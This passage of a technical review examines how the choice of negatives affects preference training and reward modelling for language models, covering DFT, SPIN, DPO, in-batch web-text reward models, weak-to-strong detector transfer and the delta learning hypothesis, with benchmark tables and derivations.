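DFT's advantage over SFT is about one point, though it was 0.44 points on Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.88 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The larger gain on Llama might mean that stronger negatives help, since that model had already learned to follow instructions before it generated its negatives, but the trained models also differed in size and starting ability. Further SFT on UltraFeedback may also have harmed the Llama model, in which case DFT may only have limited the damage.

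### More negatives, or differently prompted ones

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with one, two and four negatives per demonstration. DFT averaged 62.33, 62.84 and 62.47, SPIN averaged 57.41, 57.80 and 57.42, and SimPO stayed between 51.27 and 51.54. More negatives from the same weak generator did not fix any of the losses that failed. DFT improved more clearly from one negative to two on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses. The researchers suspect that four negatives led to overfitting, because four worked better than two on a larger set of 395,000 math examples.

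In *SPACE*, additional negatives gave a clearer gain. Training also started from base Mistral 7B, which generated the first negatives, but the 50,000 demonstrations came from another dataset, UltraChat. After the first round of the *SPACE* method, the average over ten tests was 50.18 with one negative per demonstration, 51.25 with three and 51.06 with seven. The corresponding IFEval scores were 26.96, 36.05 and 36.93. By the third round, after the model had generated new negatives twice, the three averages were within a tenth of a point of one another. Training with seven negatives took about four times as long as training with one.

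Instructing the base model to answer unhelpfully raised DFT's average from 62.44, with the same chat format and no instruction, to 62.84. An instruction to answer truthfully gave 62.35. Guo and colleagues attribute the gain to more challenging negatives, but they report no margins for the different prompts, and unhelpful answers would presumably be easier to tell from good ones. Fewer false negatives could also explain the gain, if an untuned model follows the instruction. Sampling temperature mattered about as much, with averages between 62.15 and 62.84 for temperatures from 0 to 1.

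All of these DFT variants beat SFT, and they differ by less than a point. Changing the loss while keeping the negatives fixed moved the average by more than eleven points. DFT is evidently not very sensitive to how one samples from a base model. But every sample came from the same untuned generator, so these tests do not show how DFT would respond to a better generator.

### Why the pairwise losses failed

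Easy negatives are one possible cause. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split DPO's gradient into a part that raises the likelihood of the preferred response and a part that lowers the likelihood of the rejected one. The pair's weight multiplies both parts, so making the negative unlikely also shrinks the part that raises the demonstration's likelihood. With a 300-token negative and β = 0.1, the largest value that Guo and colleagues tried for SPIN, lowering the negative's log-likelihood by 0.2 nats per token produces a margin of 6. That leaves the pair almost no weight, even if the demonstration has not become any more likely.

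This matters most for a model that has not yet learned from the demonstrations. After SFT, it matters less if the model learns little more from them, but a base model trained with SPIN can learn from them only through this loss. DPO-p does not solve the problem, because its penalty only stops the demonstration from becoming less likely than it was under the base model.

The missing likelihood term explains much of the damage. Adding the SFT loss to SimPO, with the same starting model and negatives, raised the average from 51.40 to 60.13 and GSM8K from 2.58 to 42.53. ORPO, which also includes an SFT loss, scored slightly above SFT on average and higher than any other method on IFEval, which would be unexpected if the negatives alone caused the damage.

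A likelihood term alone is not enough, however. When Guo and colleagues removed the running average from DFT, its average score fell to 52.45, with 22.14 on GSM8K and 19.96 on IFEval. They attribute this to a poorer estimate of the gradient. Judging from the formula, another reason may be that w/u is always 1 without the running average, so training keeps pushing the negatives down at full strength however unlikely they already are. The losses that did well keep raising the likelihood of the demonstrations while the push against the negatives fades, whereas in SPIN both fade together.

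The rewards recorded in *SPACE* support this account. During SPIN's first round, the implicit reward of the demonstrations fell, and the margin grew only because the reward of the negatives fell faster. Over five rounds, SPIN's average score stayed between 47.82 and 49.33, compared with 48.42 for the untuned model. The method proposed in *SPACE* uses the classifier loss, which has separate terms for the demonstration and the negative. In its first round, with negatives from the same untuned model, it raised the demonstrations' reward and scored 50.18, compared with 48.51 for SPIN. In the same experiments, a repeated version of SimPO kept the GSM8K score between 34 and 42, so training a base model against its own samples does not by itself cause the collapse to 2.58.

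### Starting from an SFT model

Guo and colleagues note that earlier work did find gains from self-generated negatives, but started from an SFT model. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, SPIN raised the ten-test average of Zephyr, an SFT version of Mistral 7B, from 38.56 to a peak of 41.14. But Zephyr began with only 25.85 on GSM8K and 2.76 on IFEval, below the scores in *SPACE* for the untuned Mistral. SPIN's best scores on these two tests, 36.62 and 22.88, were roughly at the untuned level, so some of the gain may be recovery of abilities that SFT had suppressed. The likelihood problem also persisted. In the second round, demonstrations received higher rewards than generated responses but had lower likelihoods.

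Starting DPO from an SFT model did not help with Guo and colleagues' negatives, which were the base model's responses. After SFT on the UltraFeedback demonstrations, DPO with these negatives gave an average of 58.57, lower than the 61.79 of SFT alone. DPO with UltraFeedback's own losing responses gave 62.98. Both DPO runs followed the same kind of SFT, so this comparison is the best evidence that the negatives themselves mattered.

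| Negatives for DPO after SFT | Five multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's responses | 70.57 | 30.71 | 26.43 | 58.57 |
| UltraFeedback's losing responses | 69.13 | 47.54 | 47.69 | 62.98 |

The ideal solution for DPO suggests why. With π_ref for the model at the start of DPO, setting the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) equal to the ideal score log(μ/ν), up to a constant for each prompt, gives

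π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( μ(y|x)/ν(y|x) )^(1/β).

After SFT, π_ref already resembles the demonstrator. If ν is the base model, DPO's optimum multiplies π_ref by the probability ratio between demonstrator and base model again, this time raised to the tenth power when β = 0.1. Training stops long before this limit, but it moves the model past the demonstrator in every way that tuned text differs from untuned text, including style. UltraFeedback's losing responses come mostly from other instruction-tuned models, so they share much of that style with the preferred responses, and more of the remaining difference is in quality.

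The swap still changes more than the strength of the generator. UltraFeedback's pairs are labeled with which response is better, while Guo and colleagues only assumed that the base model's responses were worse. The SFT model also generated neither set of negatives, unlike in SPIN, where each round's negatives come from the model about to be trained. Running DPO with the SFT model's own responses to the same prompts as negatives would separate these explanations better, because it would keep the negatives unlabeled while removing most of the difference between tuned and untuned text.

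## Scorers trained on unrelated text or on a weak generator's text

Text about something else is an even easier negative than the previous section's base model responses, which at least responded to the prompt. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models using only this kind of negative. They took the negatives from web pages about mathematics, and nobody labeled any of the data.

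### In-batch negatives

Fan and colleagues cut web text into passages of 1,536 tokens and split each passage into a 512-token prefix, which acts as the prompt, and a 1,024-token continuation. A training batch holds B passages. For each prefix, the true continuation takes the place of the demonstration, and the continuations of the other B − 1 passages are the negatives, known as in-batch negatives. If s(pᵢ, rⱼ) is the score of continuation j after prefix i, the loss is

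loss = average over all i and all j ≠ i of −log σ( s(pᵢ, rᵢ) − s(pᵢ, rⱼ) ).

This is the usual pairwise logistic loss, averaged over the B − 1 negatives of each prefix. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons without running a generator. Training used 11 million tokens in total, or about 7,200 passages. A second term in the loss penalizes large scores, because training on such easy pairs could otherwise increase the margins indefinitely.

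An advantage of in-batch negatives over samples from a weak model is that the reward model cannot lower its loss by using length, format, vocabulary or any other property of the continuation alone. Every continuation is the preferred text after its own prefix and a negative after all the others. Suppose the reward model ignored the prefix and scored continuation i above continuation j by d because i is longer. Its loss on this pair would be −log σ(d) after i's prefix and −log σ(−d) after j's. These losses add up to at least 2 ln 2, which is their sum when d = 0, so preferring the longer continuation does not help. Only a match between prefix and continuation can lower the loss, although the match may be superficial, such as the same notation or the same website's boilerplate.

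### Relevance without correctness

The ideal score here, by the density-ratio result, is log p(r | prefix) − log p(r), where p(r) is the probability of the continuation in the whole corpus. The score is high for text that the prefix makes much more likely. With unlimited data, it would also partly reflect correctness, since a math problem on the web is followed by the right answer more often than by any particular wrong one.

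A reward model can reach a very small loss without checking any answers. For example, one page in the training data contains a problem about the height of a room whose floor measures 24 by 48 feet and whose space diagonal is 56 feet. The correct answer is 16 feet. If the other passages in the batch are about probability or derivatives, the reward model can pick the true continuation because it mentions rooms and diagonals. The batch is very unlikely to contain a solution to the same problem that arrives at 18 feet, so training hardly ever penalizes that mistake. The loss can teach the reward model to recognize relevance and coherence, including whether a text keeps using the same quantities and symbols, but it does little to teach the model which of two relevant answers is right.

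Relevance also seems to be learned quickly, since the margins leveled off after 1.5 to 2 million tokens, at around 4 points with the penalty on large scores. A pair with a margin of 4 has a weight of only about 0.02 in the gradient. Fan and colleagues also scored some of the same text with Skywork-Reward, a public reward model trained on curated preference pairs. It too scored the true continuations about 4 points higher, so ordinary preference training evidently teaches this distinction as well.

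### Benchmark scores and harder negatives

RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores a good answer above worse ones. Version 1 has one worse answer per prompt and version 2 usually has three, so guessing scores about 50% on version 1 and 25% on version 2. The last column shows the best result that Fan and colleagues list for other reward models of similar size.

| Starting model | RewardBench 1 | RewardBench 2 | Best of similar size, RewardBench 2 |
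|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.0 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.6 | 36.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 | 68.8 |

The scores are above chance but, except for the largest model's, far below those of the best preference-trained models. The Qwen models also scored higher before training, so training on web text accounts for only part of their scores. On Llama 3B, training improved the RewardBench 2 average by up to 7.7 points, the math subset by up to 16.1 and the safety subset by up to 5.4. The safety gain is surprising because the model was trained on math pages. The average gain grew with the number of negatives, from 1.0 point with a batch size of 8 to 6.7 with 16 and 7.7 with 32.

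Splitting passages only at sentence boundaries reduced the average gain from 7.7 points to 0.8, which Fan and colleagues attribute to easier negatives. This procedure discards many spans of text, so a batch mostly contains passages from unrelated pages. The ordinary procedure often puts consecutive chunks of the same page in one batch, so the reward model has to identify which chunk follows which.

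This explanation is plausible, but they report no margins for the two versions. Cutting a sentence in the middle could even make the true continuation easier to spot, since it has to complete the sentence. The reported gains are also peaks from different points in training. With sentences preserved, every group of subsets peaked at a gain of 1.7 or more, so the peaks cannot all come from a single checkpoint with an average gain of 0.8.

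### Best-of-N and policy training

In best-of-N selection on math problems, all the candidates address the same problem, so a reward that recognized only the subject would not help choose among them. But selecting with the reward model trained from Llama 3B raised Llama 3.1 8B's best GSM8K accuracy by more than 5 points compared with selecting with the same reward model before training. Without the penalty on large scores, the gain was 2.8 points, and with many candidates the selected answers became worse than random picks. Gains were small or absent when the candidates came from a 1-billion-parameter model.

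Fan and colleagues also used the reward model trained from Qwen 7B to train two Llama models with reinforcement learning. As a control, they repeated this with the same Qwen model before any reward training, when its scoring layer was still random. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Llama 3B, MATH | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
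| Untrained reward model | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-trained reward looks competitive with Skywork, and in places the untrained one does too. On MATH with the 3B model, the untrained reward model already gave 13.1 of the 15.2 points gained. Training on web text added 0.7 to 2.1 points across the four columns. Each result is also the best of five epochs on the test set, which inflates the scores of every trained policy. The policies may have learned to finish within the 512-token limit or to use the format that the answer checker accepts, and neither would require a reward that depends on whether the mathematics is correct.

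### From weak generators to stronger ones

Samples from a weak language model are at least on topic, so a discriminator has to find flaws in the writing itself. What it learns helps it judge better text only if that text has some of the same flaws. Researchers first tested this in 2019 while trying to detect machine-written text. In *Real or Fake?*, Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019) trained discriminators to tell human passages from passages in which a language model had written 20 or 40 of the 160 tokens. They used two generators, a convolutional network and a transformer. OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes a similar test with generators of different sizes. Random guessing would be 50% accurate in both tests.

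| Discriminator trained on | Accuracy on the weaker generator | Accuracy on the stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (weaker) | 92.9 | 81.2 |
| Transformer (stronger) | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters (weaker) | 99.3 | 79.3 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters (stronger) | 96.9 | 96.0 |

In the first test, discriminators transferred about equally well in both directions. Compared with a discriminator trained on the same generator's text, one trained on the other generator's text was 6.7 points less accurate on transformer text and 6.4 points less accurate on convolutional text. Accuracy fell by 11.7 points when the discriminator moved from convolutional to transformer text and by only 1.4 in the other direction, but this doesn't show that transformer text was better training material, because it was harder to detect overall. The two generators were also nearly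 equal in strength.

The GPT-2 models differ in size by a factor of twelve, and they do show the asymmetry. Training on the small model's text led to a loss of 16.7 points on the large model's text, while training on the large model's text led to a loss of only 2.4 points on the small model's. The loss seems to grow with the gap in size. Bakhtin and colleagues fine-tuned a discriminator on text from the smallest GPT-2 and tested it on text from the three larger ones. When the text was sampled only from the most likely tokens, this discriminator scored 0.7, 2.9 and 4.8 points lower, from the smallest of the three to the largest, than discriminators fine-tuned on each model's own text.

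The sampling method can matter even more than the size of the generator. In the OpenAI test, a discriminator was trained on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with each token drawn from the 40 most likely. It was about 99% accurate on such text but about 50% accurate on text the same model produced without this restriction, apparently because it had learned to recognize the sampling rule.

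Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* why text from a weak generator makes poor training data. The discriminator only has to detect obvious artifacts. Bad machine text also has a simpler structure than human text, so the discriminator can lower its loss more easily by learning what the negatives look like than by learning what good writing looks like. The benefit was modest even with a fairly strong generator. When Deng and colleagues used the discriminator's scores to choose among 10,000 samples per prompt, people preferred the result to an ordinary sample in 56% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the discriminator.

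Transfer to much worse text can also fail. Bakhtin and colleagues found that their discriminators rated random text as more human than real text. Swapping neighboring words in a human passage also improved its rating. The discriminators had learned to detect patterns in their generator's text, and random text has none of those patterns. This would matter for a reward model if reinforcement learning led the policy to produce incoherent text. Random sequences alone would not be good negatives either. Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, point out that random sequences take very little compute to generate, but one would have to draw a great many before finding any close to real text.

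### Detection and quality in newer models

One result looks much more favorable to weak generators. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on text from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and tested it on text from five newer open models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. On average, the classifier gave a random machine text a higher machine score than a random human text with probability 0.949, within 0.002 of the figure for classifiers trained on each newer model.

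The classifier's only two features were how predictable the text is and how rarely it repeats phrases. People regularly use unlikely words, but common sampling methods exclude them, whether the model is old or new. A classifier restricted to such features cannot rely on quirks that only GPT-2 has.

Other recent studies show that a generator's size does little to predict how well detectors transfer. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers worked well on five unseen models as long as the subject matter stayed the same. The hardest model to detect had 1.5 billion parameters and the easiest had 13 billion. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) reports that detectors trained on text from Qwen and Solar transferred worse to Llama's text, which differs in features such as the use of the past tense. *C-HAT-Bench*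 (2026) found that, for Chinese text, training on a generator's own output did not always give the best detector for that generator.

A classifier that detects machine text well is not necessarily a good reward. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that their classifier's ability to recognize machine text transferred almost perfectly from a weak generator to strong ones. But the correlation between their machine scores and human quality ratings of 300 texts was only 0.097, which was not statistically significant.

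### Off-topic responses as added negatives

Unrelated text can still be useful alongside better pairs. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) started with 700,000 labeled preference pairs, in which about 60% of the preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones. For each pair, it added comparisons involving responses to two other prompts. Either response to the original prompt is labeled better than any response to another prompt, and two off-topic responses are labeled a tie.

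The most valuable of these additions rank a prompt's own rejected response above the preferred response to another prompt. If preferred responses tend to be longer, the longer response often loses in these pairs. In the earlier worked example, such a pair's margin would be relevance minus the surface feature, so training on it lowers the surface weight. This effect fades once the relevance weight is large enough to decide the pair easily. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of the additions and kept only those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. About a third remained, for a total of 2.4 million training examples.

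| Test | Labeled pairs only | With off-topic responses |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench, average | 80.6 | 84.2 |
| Best of 64, length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 | 40.5 | 62.8 |
| Best of 64, average length in characters | 2,992 | 1,770 |

The gain in best-of-64 is large, and the selected responses are much shorter, as one would expect if the additions weakened a preference for length. DPO on pairs labeled by the two reward models improved similarly, from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the ties changed little. Liu and colleagues also planted a surface feature by adding a stock opening phrase to 10% of the preferred responses. The reward model trained with off-topic responses was less likely to select answers with that phrase. *Adversarial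 Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the method effective.

Reasoning got worse by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in math and code, which would explain why reasoning didn't improve but not why it got worse. The added pairs may have diluted the labeled ones, which made up less than 30% of the enlarged training set. A reward model can learn which of two solutions is correct from labeled pairs, but not from off-topic responses.

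The same additions are possible when the data consist of demonstrations and samples. A developer could train the reward model to score a generator's response to the right prompt above an expert's response to a different prompt. Some pairs would then have the expert's style in the lower-scored response, and the developer would need no extra labels.

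## Pairs of models of different sizes: how large the quality gap should be

An untuned base model, an SFT model and a page of unrelated text are only a few points on the scale of generator strength. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) covered the scale more evenly, using seven models of one family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how results change with the gap in quality between the preferred response and the negative. Their preferred responses came from language models, not experts, and they trained no separate reward model. They trained a student model with DPO and, as in the Mistral experiments, measured benchmark performance.

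### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues call the quality gap within a pair the delta. They hypothesize that a pair can improve a student that already writes better than either response, as long as the preferred response is better than the negative in some useful way. SFT on the same preferred responses should hurt the student, or at best have no effect, because it teaches the student to imitate weaker responses than its own. In a first test, they removed the responses of stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. The model's average over eight benchmarks was 63.9 before this training, 56.1 after SFT on the preferred responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs.

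In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open SFT model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had built preference data by collecting responses from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and having GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, and replaced the responses. In their best dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct wrote every negative. They needed no judge because they labeled the responses by model size.

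| Preferred model over rejected model | Preferred model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 |

These are averages over 11 benchmarks, and the gains vary between benchmarks. More than a third of the gain from 57.2 to 63.4 comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the student rose from 12.2 to 36.1 although Qwen 3B scores only 17.8. That is clear evidence for the hypothesis. The gain on MATH, from 31.2 to 42.6, is weaker evidence because Qwen 3B scores 63.1 there, so the student may simply have learned from a model that is better at math. On GSM8K, Llama 3B is slightly worse than the student, but its pairs still raised the student's accuracy from 76.0 to 81.5.

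The size rule agreed with GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of the pairs, so by that judge about one pair in five contained a false negative. Replacing the rule's labels with GPT-4o's on the same responses did not help the student, which averaged 62.9. The rule may agree with correctness at a different rate. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked seven size-ordered pairs of models against known answers on search and reasoning tasks. The larger models were right more often, but only 17.6% to 23.6% of the response pairs had one right and one wrong answer. In the rest, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness gave the student no basis for preferring either response.

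Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses over those of the 3B model in its family, and its score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels as a control, the score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. SFT on its own responses gave 62.7. The differences are small but in the predicted directions.

Reversal does not always do harm, however. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, took both responses to math problems from one 4-billion-parameter model and trained an 8-billion-parameter student with DPO. Preferring right answers over wrong ones worked best, raising accuracy from 71.1% to 73.0%, but preferring wrong answers over right ones also produced a small gain. Some of DPO's benefit in that setting evidently does not depend on whether the preferred response's final answer is correct.

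### Twenty-one gaps

Geng and colleagues trained a student on each of the 21 possible pairs of seven models, always treating the larger model's response as the preferred one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap is the difference between the two models' average scores. The student's benchmark average rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then stayed flat. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. The gap for the 3B-over-1.5B pair was already past the point where the curve levels off, which helps explain how that pair could match data whose preferred responses scored much higher (4.44, compared with 3.98).

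DPO's weighting of pairs may contribute to the plateau, since pairs with large margins barely affect training. But Geng and colleagues report no margins for the 21 datasets, and the student may instead have reached the limit of what it could learn from these prompts.

Better preferred responses helped the student, but added little once they were above its own level. The student gained less than the quality gap would predict when the preferred responses came from the 1.5B model, probably because that model was much weaker than the student. DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model even beat SFT on the 72B model's responses, although earlier SFT on strong data may have left this student with little more to gain from imitation.

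Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than before training. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72B model, while the negatives came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During training, the likelihood of both the preferred and the negative responses fell. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between their changes in log-likelihood. Suppose the preferred response loses 10 nats of log-likelihood and the negative loses 30. With β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13. But the student is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred response, and probability has moved to responses that are not in the data.

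Geng and colleagues suggest that the damage is greatest when both responses are far better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because both models in the 32B-over-14B pair were also strong, and training on that pair did not push the student below its starting point. Geng and colleagues leave open which properties of a gap, apart from its size, make it useful.

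A developer who pairs expert demonstrations with the student's own samples is unlikely to have this problem, because those negatives are no better than the student's current output. The problem could arise if the negatives came from a second strong model.

### Wide gaps in Olmo 3 and later models

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used a much wider gap. For the reasoning version, it paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, which average 83.2 and 35.1 on ten benchmarks. The student, a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, started at 70.3. Further SFT on the 32B responses lowered its average to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, although the student's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

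Surprisingly, a student with an average score of 70.3 got worse after imitating a model with an average of 83.2. The developers conjecture that the model's responses were weaker than the data the student had already seen in SFT. If so, a model's benchmark scores poorly predict how useful its responses are as demonstrations.

For the version without long reasoning, they tried both pairs ordered by model size and pairs that GPT-4.1 chose from a pool of models. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

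| Preference data | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer generators and a newer judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the candidates | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst candidate as the negative | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and size-ordered pairs together | 60.4 |

Using better generators and a better judge did not raise the score at first. The developers suspected that nearly all the candidates had become too good, so the preferred response and the negative hardly differed. Choosing worse negatives recovered about two points. The step from 56.3 to 57.4 is the most relevant here, because the developers changed how they picked the negative but kept the same pool of generators.

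At least one later open model reused the reasoning pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. After the first run, the model performed worse than it had after SFT. The pairs probably did not cause this, because the same recipe had not harmed a dense model, which has no such routing, and the problem went away after the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load among subnetworks.

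### Changing only the negative

When the preferred responses are expert demonstrations, a developer can choose only the negatives. Both the preferred responses and the negatives varied across the 21 Qwen datasets. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) varied one while holding the other fixed. The model trained was again Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and a public reward model's scores were used to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst. The results below are for UltraFeedback prompts, with AlpacaEval 2 scores corrected for length.

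| Preferred response | Negative | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

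On AlpacaEval 2, raising the quality of the preferred response from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the quality of the negative from high to worst added 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred response's quality matters most and that the negative's quality has no consistent effect. The AlpacaEval results fit the first conclusion well. The second holds for their smaller Open Assistant dataset, but in the table above every step down in the negative's quality improved all three scores, though the effect was small.

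This is largely compatible with Geng and colleagues' results, since a plateau also means that, past a certain gap, a worse negative adds almost nothing. The two groups disagree about the preferred response. Geng and colleagues saw gains level off once it matched the student's own quality, while Pan and colleagues saw them continue. Differences in the data could explain this. SFT on Pan and colleagues' best responses alone raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 35.8, so those responses were well worth imitating. In that respect they are closer to expert demonstrations than a 3B model's answers are.

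Pan and colleagues also explain why DPO can behave so much like SFT. Early in training, every pair has a weight of about one half. If the negatives are sampled from the current student, the part of the gradient that pushes them down then averages out to zero, because the average of ∇ log π(y′) over a model's own samples is zero. This leaves β/2 times the SFT gradient. In their experiment, DPO with negatives from the current student scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, only slightly above the 35.8 of SFT.

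An explicit reward model cannot benefit from imitation in this way because it does not generate text. Its ideal score, log(μ/ν), also depends on the generator as much as on the demonstrator. The finding that negatives matter little to DPO may therefore not apply to explicit reward models.

Lee and colleagues widened the gap by improving the preferred responses, using the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer. All the negatives came from the 3-billion-parameter model s1-3B, while the preferred responses came from six models, the largest with 49 billion parameters. The gap grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale for whether each step follows from the last. As the gap widened, the trained model kept improving on science and code but barely changed on math, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Lee and colleagues attribute the flat math results to the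 model's existing skill. The science and code gains could come from the wider gap or from the better preferred responses, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

### Why the difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model labels each input x yes or no. Each model is a direction θ, and it labels x yes if x is within 90° of θ. The correct labels are defined in the same way by a direction θ*. Inputs are equally likely in every direction, so accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*. A model 36° from θ* is wrong on 36/180 of inputs, so it is 80% accurate.

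Two teachers label each input. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's answer to the worse teacher's, with a loss equal to minus the difference in log-probability. When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the input has no effect. When they disagree, the student moves toward the better teacher's answer. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

u_c − u_r,

where u_c and u_r are arrows of length one that point in the directions of the better and the worse teacher. The better teacher points more nearly at the truth, so this difference always has a part that points toward the truth. It also has a sideways part, which comes from the teachers' errors. Training helps at first if

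(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · e₀ · (e_c − e_r).

Here α is the cosine of the angle between a model's arrow and the truth, e is the sideways part of that arrow, and the subscript 0 marks the student. The second dot on the right is a dot product, which is positive when the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. The left side grows with the gap between the teachers. The right side is large when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's error.

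In two dimensions, a model can err only to the left or right of the truth. In this example, an 80% accurate student is 36° to the left, a 70% accurate teacher is 54° to one side or the other, and a 60% accurate teacher is 72° to one side or the other. The table shows the student's accuracy after adding 0.2 × (u_c − u_r) to its arrow, and the accuracy it would approach if training continued indefinitely.

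| Better teacher errs | Worse teacher errs | After a short training | After endless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 81.7% | 85% |
| Right | Right | 80.3% | 85% |
| Right | Left | 91.5% | 55% |
| Left | Right | 73.7% | 55% |

Three of the four arrangements help at first, even though both teachers are worse than the student. The fourth does harm because the better teacher shares the student's error and the worse teacher has the opposite one, so learning to be more like the better teacher increases the student's existing error. When both teachers err in the same direction, their errors largely cancel and long training is safe, which is a reason to take both generators from one family. If they err in opposite directions, training for too long eventually harms the student, even when it helps at first.

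With many dimensions, errors in random directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the right side of the condition is close to zero. For a student and teachers with these same accuracies, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But language models do not err in random directions. Models trained on similar text share many mistakes, and two sizes of one model can differ consistently in things other than skill. For example, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that pairs from two sizes of a search model, with the 7B model's outputs preferred over the 3B model's, lowered an 8B student's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points. The paper's explanation, still a guess, is that the two models had trained with different simulated search engines and so had learned different things.

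The theorem also omits the log σ of the usual pairwise loss, so easy pairs never lose weight and the guaranteed improvement keeps growing with the gap. The theorem therefore cannot explain the plateau at 0.55.

### DPO amplifies any consistent difference

Another experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that the difference between the two responses need not have much to do with quality. They defined the better response as the one with more bold section headings and trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which writes 5.9 such headings on average.

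| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

No response in the 3-over-2 data had more than three headings, yet the trained model made almost every word a heading. DPO's ideal solution explains this. It multiplies the starting model's probabilities by (μ/ν)^(1/β), where μ and ν are now the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. Suppose heading counts follow Poisson distributions, with an average of 3 in the preferred responses, 2 in the rejected responses and 5.9 in the starting model. Each extra heading then multiplies μ/ν by 1.5. With β = 0.1, that factor becomes 1.5^10, or about 58, which raises the average number of headings to 340. Real training stops far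 short of that, but the objective treats a difference in headings the same way as a difference in correct arithmetic.

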